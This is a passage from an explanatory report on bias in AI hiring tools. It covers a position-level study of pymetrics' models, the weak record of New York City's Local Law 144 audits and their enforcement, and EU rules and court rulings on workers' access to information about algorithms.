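| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
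| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The correction is necessary because the researchers ran 772 tests. At the usual 5% level, about 39 of them would show significant gaps by chance, even if the models treated everyone alike. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets a stricter standard. To accept the ten strongest results out of 100, for example, the tenth must have no more than a 0.5% probability of arising by chance. This should keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in practice, since a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

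The missing data are a bigger weakness. Only 40.2% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers did not guess the race of the others. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, so the 10.62% is a share of only 772 of the 1,746 positions. They expect the full extent of adverse impact to be greater than they could count. That is likely true of the number of people affected, but the missing answers could make the percentages too high or too low.

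The four-fifths rule is also an American standard, and many of the applicants weren't American. The most common city in the data was London. Even in the United States, a low ratio doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers also could not tell whether the models picked good workers, or whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with less adverse impact.

### How pooling hides a gap

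Suppose a hiring system selects 30 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants for one job, and 60 of 100 Black applicants and 30 of 100 white applicants for another. In each job, the impact ratio for the group selected less often is 0.5, and a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (|z| ≈ 4.3). Across both jobs, the system selects 90 of 200 applicants from each group, so the combined ratio is 1.

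Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the result by this kind of cancelling-out, using warehouse and finance jobs as its example. But only four positions in the data showed adverse impact on white applicants, so dilution by jobs with no gap probably matters more. Suppose nine jobs each select 50 of 100 people from each group, and a tenth selects 30 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white ones. The pooled rates are 48% and 51%, a ratio of 0.94, even though the tenth job has a ratio of 0.50.

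Averages can hide adverse impact even when they cover only similar jobs. For Black applicants in business and finance, the average ratio was 0.83, yet 16 of 115 positions showed adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues call relying on pooled figures alone an improper, or at best incomplete, reading of the US guidelines on employee selection, which already expect a single employer to report each position separately. They want auditors to do the same.

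### Rejected everywhere

A vendor that serves many employers can also cause a harm that doesn't depend on race. pymetrics stored each applicant's play and reused it for any other position they applied to within 330 days. Someone who applied to two employers in that time would be judged on the same games by both, so the two judgements wouldn't be independent. In 42 cases, employers shared a model, so the second score was identical to the first.

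The researchers measured how often people got no recommendation from any position they applied to. Most people (84%) had applied only once. Among the 35,712 who had applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Among the 522 who had applied to ten, 4% got none. The paper's summary gives the 4% figure, though it describes only about 21 people.

Some people will be rejected everywhere through bad luck, so the researchers compared these figures with a baseline in which each decision is independent of the others. If s₁ to sₖ are the selection rates of the k positions, the baseline is

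P(rejected by all) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If four positions each reject 41.8% of applicants, the average in these data, the baseline chance of being rejected by all four is 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The researchers calculated the baseline from the particular positions each person had applied to. The actual rate of rejection by every position was higher than the baseline for every number of applications they examined.

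Exceeding the baseline doesn't prove that the models were wrong. A person unsuited to a type of work may deserve four rejections, and independent human recruiters might all have rejected them too. Bommasani and colleagues respond with data from an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched the baseline. But the economists had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, which removes the main reason for independent recruiters to agree. The comparison therefore can't show how often ordinary hiring would reject the same real person everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality, and that this affects the finding on repeated rejection.

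The simulation gives a better idea of whether the rejected people had other chances. Since software gives the same answer to the same input, pymetrics could rerun its models on people who had never applied to those jobs. It scored a random sample of 1,000 applicants on 495 models and got usable results for 939. Even the least successful of them was recommended by 52 models.

Because nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers drew jobs only from models linked to each person's real choices, meaning models that had also scored someone who applied to the same jobs. A person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets the application in front of a recruiter.

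An audit of one employer can't detect whether other employers are rejecting the same people. Suppose two employers each receive applications from the same 100 people and recommend 50 of them. If their decisions are independent, both will reject about 25 of the same people. If they use the same model, both will reject the same 50. Either way, each employer's records show 50 recommendations, and the impact ratios may be perfect. Only someone who can track applicants across employers will see the difference, which in practice means the vendor or a researcher with the vendor's data. Regulators may also lack the authority to act, because people who are repeatedly rejected don't necessarily share a race, sex or age that the law protects.

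### Why the two results differ

The auditors checked whether pymetrics tested its models as it claimed to, while the later researchers studied what happened to applicants. The two studies can both be right, because a company can follow its testing procedure and still release models that fail in use.

The results most likely differ because the data came from different people. Before release, pymetrics tested its models on a balanced group of past players from many jobs and countries, while each real position attracted its own mix of applicants. The company could also use one model for several positions. The 2026 data contain 1,746 positions but only 555 models, so a model that passed one test might be used for three groups of applicants who played quite differently.

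The pass mark may also contribute. Suppose a model's true selection rates are 41% and 50%, a ratio of 0.82, so it passes before release. With 1,000 real applicants from each group, the measured ratio would fall below 0.8 about three times in ten. The gap would also be statistically significant, because the z-test checks whether the gap differs from zero, not whether the ratio is below four-fifths. Some of the 82 flagged positions may therefore have had models that narrowly met the four-fifths standard, and the test may have missed other positions whose models fell below it.

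Pooling explains less of the difference between the two academic studies than it might seem. The auditors in the 2021 paper didn't pool applicants across jobs, although Bommasani and colleagues link to the paper on their project website as an example of earlier work that pooled the vendor's data. The auditors checked a procedure that tests each model separately, and the company's manual told staff to repeat the adverse impact test for every combination of position and location. Pooling does explain why pymetrics' published figures looked so much better than the position-level ones.

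The applications begin about a year and a half before the audit and continue for more than two years after it. The auditors made no claims about either period. Bommasani and colleagues give one result for all four years, so it isn't clear whether the flagged models came before or after the audit, or whether the yearly retests led pymetrics to withdraw any of them.

It is also unclear why the models favoured some groups. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026) that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, she says, attitudes to risk differ between people in poverty and people who have never missed a meal. The group differences the auditors measured in 2020 are consistent with this, but Bana stresses that the study contains no causal evidence. An auditor with access to the models could test the idea by removing the measurements that differ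 most between groups and recalculating the ratios for the flagged positions.

### The owner's response and a newer pass

Harver acquired pymetrics in 2022 and advertised it at the time as an audited AI platform. Harver did not respond to a request for comment on the new findings, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. The radio programme Marketplace could not reach pymetrics either, according to its report *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*.

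Harver has continued to commission audits. BABL AI, which did the criterion audit, examined the product under New York City's law on hiring tools in 2023 and again in July 2025, when the product passed every part. The newer results are in pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*. In the 2024 data, Black applicants had the highest selection rate (59.0%) of any group large enough to compare, and Asian applicants had an impact ratio of 0.914. In the older data, Black applicants had the lowest of the four rates, so either the models or the mix of applicants and jobs must have changed.

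But these figures are pooled too, so they can't show whether the gaps at individual positions have closed, and race was unknown for about two-thirds of the applicants. In its summary, pymetrics nevertheless tells employers that the results ensure its tools are "fair and unbiased", although BABL AI's report states that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free".

Outsiders may find it harder to check in future. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU does for very large online platforms. Harver could answer the question about its current models without a new law by publishing each position's impact ratios and the number of applicants in each group.

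## Whether published bias audits protect job applicants

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish impact ratios since July 2023. It was the first law to mandate independent bias audits of commercial hiring software, so it offers the longest record of what happens when employers publish an expert's findings online, and the results so far are poor.

### What the law requires

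The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. An employer has to work through five steps.

1. **Coverage.** The employer decides whether its tool falls under the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers software based on machine learning, statistics or AI that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the DCWP's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached.
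2. **Audit.** The employer hires an independent auditor. The audit must take place within the year before the employer uses the tool, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) explains, so an employer that keeps using the tool needs a new one every year.
3. **Calculation.** The auditor works out selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.
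4. **Publication.** The employer posts a summary on the careers part of its website.
5. **Notice.** The employer tells candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. It must also tell them how to request another selection process. DLA Piper calls this a right to opt out, but NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) points out that the employer doesn't have to offer an alternative.

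Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.4 can keep using the tool under that law, provided it publishes the figure. Fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day apply to missing audits and notices. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the tool, but a different city agency enforces it.

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) describes the theory of change behind this design. Disclosure would inform applicants' choices and put pressure on employers and vendors, while a market for audits would spread good practice. For that to work, employers have to admit that their tools are covered, applicants have to find the audits, and the figures have to describe the tool as the employer uses it. Applicants also have to be able to act on what they learn, such as by applying elsewhere or complaining.

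### Looking for the audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) searched employers' websites as an applicant might. They found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, often in places where a job seeker would struggle to find them.

Wright and colleagues explain why outsiders can't tell from so few reports whether most employers were breaking the law. Suppose two companies use the same ranking tool. The first needs an audit because it says its recruiters rely mainly on the ranking, while the second doesn't because it says its recruiters give the ranking no more weight than the résumé. An outsider who finds no audit on the second company's website can't tell whether the company uses no tool, uses one that the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

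*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits themselves. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has argued for stronger audit laws. They searched for about 18 months, until early November 2024, and found 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry estimate, though much of that software may not be covered by the law.

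Even the published reports were hard to track from year to year. The city keeps no public register of audits, and some employers or auditors posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the previous year's figures. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for 13 of 25 reports from 2023. In 86% of the audits, they couldn't tell when the employer had started using the tool, although the law requires disclosure of that date. In 62%, they couldn't tell which jobs the tool was used for.

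### The auditors' experience

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. They also read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules, including some they had helped to write. They conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Labour organisations were poorly represented in the comments.

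Auditors reported that it was very hard to get data from employers and vendors. The law makes employers responsible for the audit because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. But the vendor often holds the records, so an employer may be unable to complete the audit without the vendor's help.

The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The law requires that the auditor have no financial stake in the product or the employer, but it leaves people in the market to decide much of what independence means. Groves and colleagues found four roles that were all called auditors, each offering different services. Since the law requires only a report, an auditor who wants a client to fix a biased tool has to persuade the client to pay for that separately.

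The interviews took place in the law's first six months, and some firms that had published audits declined to take part. Auditors may have better access now. But Gerchick and colleagues still found the published audits rarely stated what access the auditor had.

### What the published figures describe

The law gives preference to historical data, meaning records of real candidates, and 75% of the reports used it. The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers and jobs. Pooling can hide a gap at one position, and it allows an employer to post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on HireVue's tools, seemed to include results from the same analyses.

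Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there aren't enough historical records. In at least one audit, the auditor made up the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results don't measure how the tool treats real people.

For scoring tools, the median is a poor substitute for an employer's cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, the selection rates are 7% for men and 3% for women, and the ratio is 0.43.

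Auditors also disagreed about the formula. No ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did, generally because the auditor hadn't divided by the highest selection rate. Dividing by a lower rate raises every ratio. If the highest rate is 60%, a group with a 45% rate gets a ratio of 0.75. If the auditor divides by another group's rate of 50% instead, the ratio becomes 0.90.

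Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of the ratios they collected were above 0.8, because an audit can report up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If 4% of ratios are low and the ratios are independent, about 60% of audits with 23 ratios will contain at least one low ratio. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone, and some came from small groups, where chance has a large effect.

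Companies described the results more confidently than the data justified. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI recorded passes in its audits of Eightfold's matching model even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit that recorded any failure. This may reflect what gets published more than the firm's standards, because a client whose tool fails an audit can stop using it and publish nothing.

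### How missing answers can reverse a result

In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't stated their race or sex. The law requires the summary to say how many such people there were, but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far they could change the result. For any group, if x is the number of applicants with unknown demographics, then

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

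The left limit is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and the right limit is the rate if the tool selected them instead. Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

In an invented case, a tool selects 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 180 of 400 Black applicants, and another 200 applicants didn't state their race. The selection rate for white applicants stays at 50% throughout.

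| Assumption about the 200 people | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.90 |
| All Black, all rejected | 180 of 600 (30%) | 0.60 |
| All Black, all selected | 380 of 600 (63%) | 1.27 |
| Same racial mix as the others (57 Black), those 57 rejected | 180 of 457 (39%) | 0.79 |

The published ratio easily passes the four-fifths rule, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. It would fall below 0.8 if as few as 51 of the 200 were rejected Black applicants.

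When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that everyone in the real audits who declined to answer belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. That assumption is deliberately extreme, and it exaggerates the problem for small groups, because a few unknown applicants can change their ratios drastically. When they instead assumed the same racial mix as among the people who did answer, the share fell to 28%. They consider that assumption unlikely to hold too, so 28% isn't a best estimate. Both figures show only that the published ratios can't rule out discrimination, not that any tool discriminated.

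Auditors could easily narrow the range by finding out how many of the 200 people the tool selected, since it scored them too. Gerchick and colleagues want the law to require this. If the tool selected 90 of them, at most 110 can be Black applicants it rejected. In the worst case, it then selected 180 of 510 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.71. That is better than 0.60 but still below the line, so the problem can be fully solved only if more applicants answer the question.

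### The state's audit of the city

Enforcement depended mostly on complaints, and hardly anyone complained. The DCWP had received none by January 2024, according to NYSSCPA. In June 2025, its commissioner told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

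In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. The DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same 32. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample.

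The 17 problems are possible violations, and nobody has fully investigated them. The sample is also likely to make employers in general look more compliant than they are, because the DCWP took the 32 companies from Cornell University and ACLU lists of companies with published audits. Those lists left out employers that should have had an audit but never got one.

The Comptroller's staff also phoned the city's 311 helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. The helpline misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the DCWP, and told one caller to complain to the employer. The Comptroller counted only two real complaints about such tools, according to Hoodline (2026). Because the helpline misrouted most of the test calls, the low number of real complaints is almost no evidence that employers were following the law.

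The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, more help from the city's technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. But Timko and Schmidt report that the department refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had found.

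### What the city has done since

The DCWP got a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, and much more money in 2026. Its authorised staff rose to 561, the most it has ever had, according to *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026). In May, his list of enforcement actions included ones against delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a used car dealer, but none under Local Law 144. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October he was arguing for enforcing existing laws against AI companies. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert, names algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

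New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Hoodline describes another bill, from the spring, that would create an AI office inside the DCWP with its own online complaint portal. A portal would fix the misrouted calls, but it would not help applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them.

Other states have copied only parts of the model. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no bias audits. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to tell rejected people the main reasons for the decision. Illinois also requires notices, and since January 2026 it has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Applicants in Illinois can therefore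 invoke a rule against discriminatory results, which Local Law 144 doesn't provide.

### What a court can order

A lawsuit gives experts access that employers don't have to grant auditors under Local Law 144. In American courts, each side can demand relevant records from the other through a process called discovery, and a judge can enforce the demand. The plaintiff's expert may get applicant records, internal tests and sometimes code, usually under an order to keep them confidential. The plaintiff can also choose which questions to investigate, rather than being limited to the one set by Local Law 144.

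The leading case is Mobley v. Workday, in the federal court for northern California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected every time. Workday answered that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, a vendor could be liable for its tool's adverse impact. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

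In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. In July 2025 she ruled that the collective also included people processed through HiredScore, a screening product Workday had bought. These rulings decided who may sue and on what theory, but not whether the tools discriminate.

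HiredScore also appears in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, with audits from 2023 and 2024 whose auditor they couldn't identify. An older applicant who found them would have learned nothing relevant to the Mobley case, because Local Law 144 covers only sex, race and ethnicity. But the plaintiffs in that case can ask for data on age.

Applicants who sue get discovery only after persuading a judge that their claim is plausible, which is difficult for someone who knows only that they were rejected. In Mobley's case, the first ruling to let the claims proceed came more than a year after he sued. The parties may also settle before anyone outside the case sees what the experts found. New York law now expressly covers adverse impact, and Schwartz and Perry's *Key New York Employment Law Changes Workers Need* presents this as a new way for workers to challenge hiring software. A published audit with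 a low ratio might help such a plaintiff show that the claim is plausible, but only if the audit describes the employer's own applicants.

### A badly made law or the wrong reader

One explanation for the law's weak results is that the city designed and enforced it badly, and much of the evidence fits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, auditors may use invented scores, nobody keeps a register, and the agency in charge said it lacked the expertise. All of this can be changed, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central register, a standard format, ranges that account for missing data, measures based on employers' real cut-offs, and visible penalties. They add that adopting all ten of their recommendations probably still wouldn't be enough.

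The other explanation is that an expert's audit can't protect applicants if they have to read it and act on it themselves. Hilke Schellmann, who co-wrote the stability audit of personality tools, told Columbia News Service (*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*) that job seekers are rejected or hear nothing, and don't know why. Applicants who do find the audit learn how the tool treated groups in the past, but not whether it misjudged them personally. They also can't easily apply elsewhere instead, because they need a job and the next employer may use the same vendor.

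The low number of complaints doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Applicants may have stayed silent because they didn't know about the tools, or they may have called 311 and reached the wrong agency. The studies mostly looked at documents, employers and auditors, so there is little direct evidence of what applicants do when they read an audit. No city has yet tried a well-enforced version of the law.

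The Comptroller's review is more informative, because it found the 17 possible violations in audits that companies had already published. Publication exposed problems once trained people checked the audits against a list of requirements. Bad enforcement explains why nothing followed in those cases, but there was little reason to expect applicants to find the same faults, some of which concerned statistical methods and auditors' contracts.

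A stricter law would probably produce better audits and more of them, but it would help applicants mainly through regulators, lawyers and researchers. A pass mark would help applicants most, since a failing tool would have to change whether or not any applicant had read the report. It would also give employers a stronger reason to pool their data or pick a favourable sample, so the city would have to close those loopholes first.

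## Whether workers can see and use what experts see

Job applicants in New York have to find and read the bias audits themselves. People who already have work may have a union or a works council (a body elected by the staff) to read technical documents for them. In the EU, they also have legal rights to some of that information. The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. The AI Act covers certain AI systems in any workplace, and Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils rights over many kinds of software.

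### Who may see what

The table compares the three laws. The wording for app workers comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024). "High-risk" is the AI Act's term for systems that must meet its strictest requirements, including most AI for hiring and managing staff.

| | Platform Work Directive | AI Act | German Works Constitution Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual worker | Information "in a concise form" on systems that directly affect them, more on request, and reasons for decisions | Notice of a high-risk system, and "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in some decisions | How the employer calculates their pay and rates their work, and their own personnel file |
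| Worker representatives | Information "in a comprehensive and detailed form" on all relevant systems, before use | Notice of a high-risk system, before use | Timely information and documents on planned uses of AI, and a say over monitoring software |
| Expert they appoint | Helps them examine the matter, with no separate right of access | No right to appoint one | Advises the works council, under a duty of confidentiality |
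| Authority | The detailed information on request, and evidence it orders the platform to disclose | Technical documentation and data, and source code in limited cases | No inspectorate of its own; a conciliation committee or labour court settles disputes |

Data protection authorities in every EU country can also investigate under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as Italy's did at Foodinho. But an expert whom workers appoint under the directive or the German law has no comparable power to open a database, and depends on what the employer gives the representatives or agrees to show.

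### Two levels of detail for app workers

Under the directive, a platform has to disclose which kinds of decision its systems take or support, the data and "main parameters" those systems use, the "relative importance" of those parameters, and the grounds for blocking an account or refusing payment. A courier gets a short version of this information by the first working day and again before any change that affects working conditions. According to the directive's preamble, this version should be simple and understandable. Couriers can ask for the detailed version, which their representatives get automatically.

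Under the directive, people applying to work for a platform get the short version before selection starts. The platform must tell them which characteristics a tool assesses, as New York's notices do, and also how much the main ones count.

Even the detailed version needn't contain the code, the training data or any test results. It may also leave out something important, such as the rescaling in Glovo's excellence score. The directive arguably requires a platform to disclose such a step, because the information must cover how a person's behaviour influences decisions. But a courier who has never heard of the rescaling can't know that it is missing.

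Couriers have stronger rights when a decision goes against them. They can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the training and authority to deal with it. Only a human may block an account, and the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the block takes effect. If the courier asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. A courier blocked on a Friday evening would know why before the weekend, but could lose two weekends' shifts while waiting.

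The platform must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", which could mean either the original decision or the outcome of the review. If it means the original, a courier who asks for a review on day ten could get the reply on day 24, ten days after the correction was due.

Some of the directive's protections don't depend on workers reading anything. Platforms may not use their automated systems to collect data about people while they are not working or offering to work, to process data on their emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether they will join a union or strike. An authority can enforce these bans even if no one who understands the system has complained.

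The directive should also make it easier for workers to pool their data. Platforms must give workers free tools to export the data their work generates, including ratings, and must send it directly to a third party if the worker asks. Worker Info Exchange had to obtain such data through individual requests, complaints and lawyers. Representatives can also ask for average hours and income, which would give them figures for bargaining without waiting for couriers to donate their data.

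### Joint evaluations and the representatives' expert

At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how individual decisions affect people's working conditions and equal treatment, "with the involvement of workers' representatives". If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of someone's rights, it must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or switching it off. It must send information on the evaluation to the representatives, and to workers and authorities on request.

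The platform carries out this evaluation itself, so it is not an independent audit. The staff in charge must have enough training and authority to overrule the software, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. But the directive doesn't say what "involvement" means. Representatives might help choose the questions, or they might see a finished draft and get a week to comment. The difference matters because an evaluation that accepted Uber's definition of hourly pay, for example, would ignore the waiting time that drivers were complaining about.

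An evaluation of equal treatment also needs data on who belongs to which group. The directive bans platforms from using their automated systems to infer people's ethnic origin, disability or health, which protects workers but rules out some easier ways of measuring discrimination. A platform would probably have to ask people to volunteer the information, and would then have the same problem with missing answers as the New York audits.

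The representatives may bring in "an expert of their choice" when they need one to examine a planned system or a substantial change and form an opinion. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country concerned must pay the expert's expenses, "provided that they are proportionate". Governments may limit how often representatives can ask for an expert, as long as the help remains effective.

The biggest limit is employment status. The directive's rules on information and explanations also cover self-employed couriers, though a separate EU regulation governs reviews of decisions for some who count as business users. Only the representatives of people who have an employment contract, or whom the law treats as employees, have the right to be consulted and therefore the right to an expert. Representatives of the self-employed can get the detailed information, but only to protect those people's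 personal data. The directive tries to narrow this gap by presuming that someone is an employee where the facts indicate direction and control, and a platform that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Until their status is settled, thousands of couriers could be entitled to a detailed description of an algorithm but not to a company-funded expert to explain it.

If platform workers have no representatives, the platform must inform them directly, in writing and in plain language, but they do not get an expert.

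### Four countries met the deadline

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Haász (2026), citing EUobserver, adds Lithuania to the list and reports that about ten others had finished consultations or published work plans by the deadline. A few more, such as Sweden and Bulgaria, already complied with parts of the directive.

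That leaves 23 of the 27 member states late. A directive generally creates duties for private companies only through national law, so in most of the EU a courier can't yet demand the short document or the written reasons from a platform. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, also reports union warnings that other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the EU's top court has fined several for missing similar deadlines. Even in the four countries that were on time, it is too early to have evidence on whether the new rights help anyone.

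### Where the AI Act sends its information

The AI Act applies to AI systems used to recruit, promote or dismiss people, monitor and evaluate their performance, or allocate tasks according to their behaviour or traits. It requires much documentation, but little of it goes to workers. The vendor, which the Act calls a provider, must give employers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and how people should oversee it. The vendor also keeps technical documentation on how it designed, trained and tested the system. Authorities can demand this documentation and the data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to check whether the system complies and have exhausted other methods.

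The EU AI Act requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It doesn't require employers to share the system's instructions or technical documentation, though they may do so. A German works council could probably ask for the instructions as documents it needs to do its job.

The vendor of an employment system also assesses its own compliance with the requirements, and no outside body has to approve the result before sale. A works council that obtained the documentation would be reading the vendor's own account of its product, much like a customer reading about HireVue's audit in HireVue's press release. Unlike with the press release, an authority can later check the account and punish the vendor if it is false.

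None of these duties applies to employment systems yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* and the Slovenian regulator's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* both give the new date for high-risk employment systems as 2 December 2027. The Act has already banned, since February 2025, AI that infers workers' emotions from data such as their voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre in the EU that scores its agents' mood from their voices would have to explain to an authority why the ban doesn't apply, regardless of what it tells the agents.

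### Trade secrets and the logic of a decision

While the newer laws are delayed, people who want to know how an algorithm judged them mostly rely on the GDPR, which gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Companies have often responded that the logic is a trade secret, and two sets of rulings address that claim.

The first ruling came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023. London drivers, backed by their union, had asked the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola how their software matched drivers with passengers, set prices and calculated the likelihood of fraud. The court granted most of the requests. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the companies had to disclose, at an aggregated level, the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, in enough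 detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information, so withholding all of it was neither necessary nor proportionate.

The format of the data mattered as well as its content. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had sent drivers a general description of their data as a PDF, and that the court ruled a PDF isn't a structured, machine-readable format. The format matters to an analyst who wants to combine hundreds of files, even if a single driver might not care.

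The Dutch court limited the right to decisions taken entirely by software. Metikoš criticises this because the regulation requires the information "at least in those cases", which could leave room for others. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request about a decision that wasn't fully automated. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company could avoid giving the information by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Uber made a similar argument, and the court rejected it after finding that the human reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The Platform Work Directive avoids this problem for app workers because it covers decisions that software merely supports.

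The drivers won, but they didn't get the information straight away. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply.

The EU's highest court dealt with trade secrets in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit, although the assessment used to turn her down had found her not creditworthy. The Viennese court hearing the case appointed an expert to decide what the company would have to disclose. As the judgment on the legal database BAILII records, the expert listed:

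- the personal data used to calculate the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that list, somebody could have checked whether the company used the formula it disclosed.

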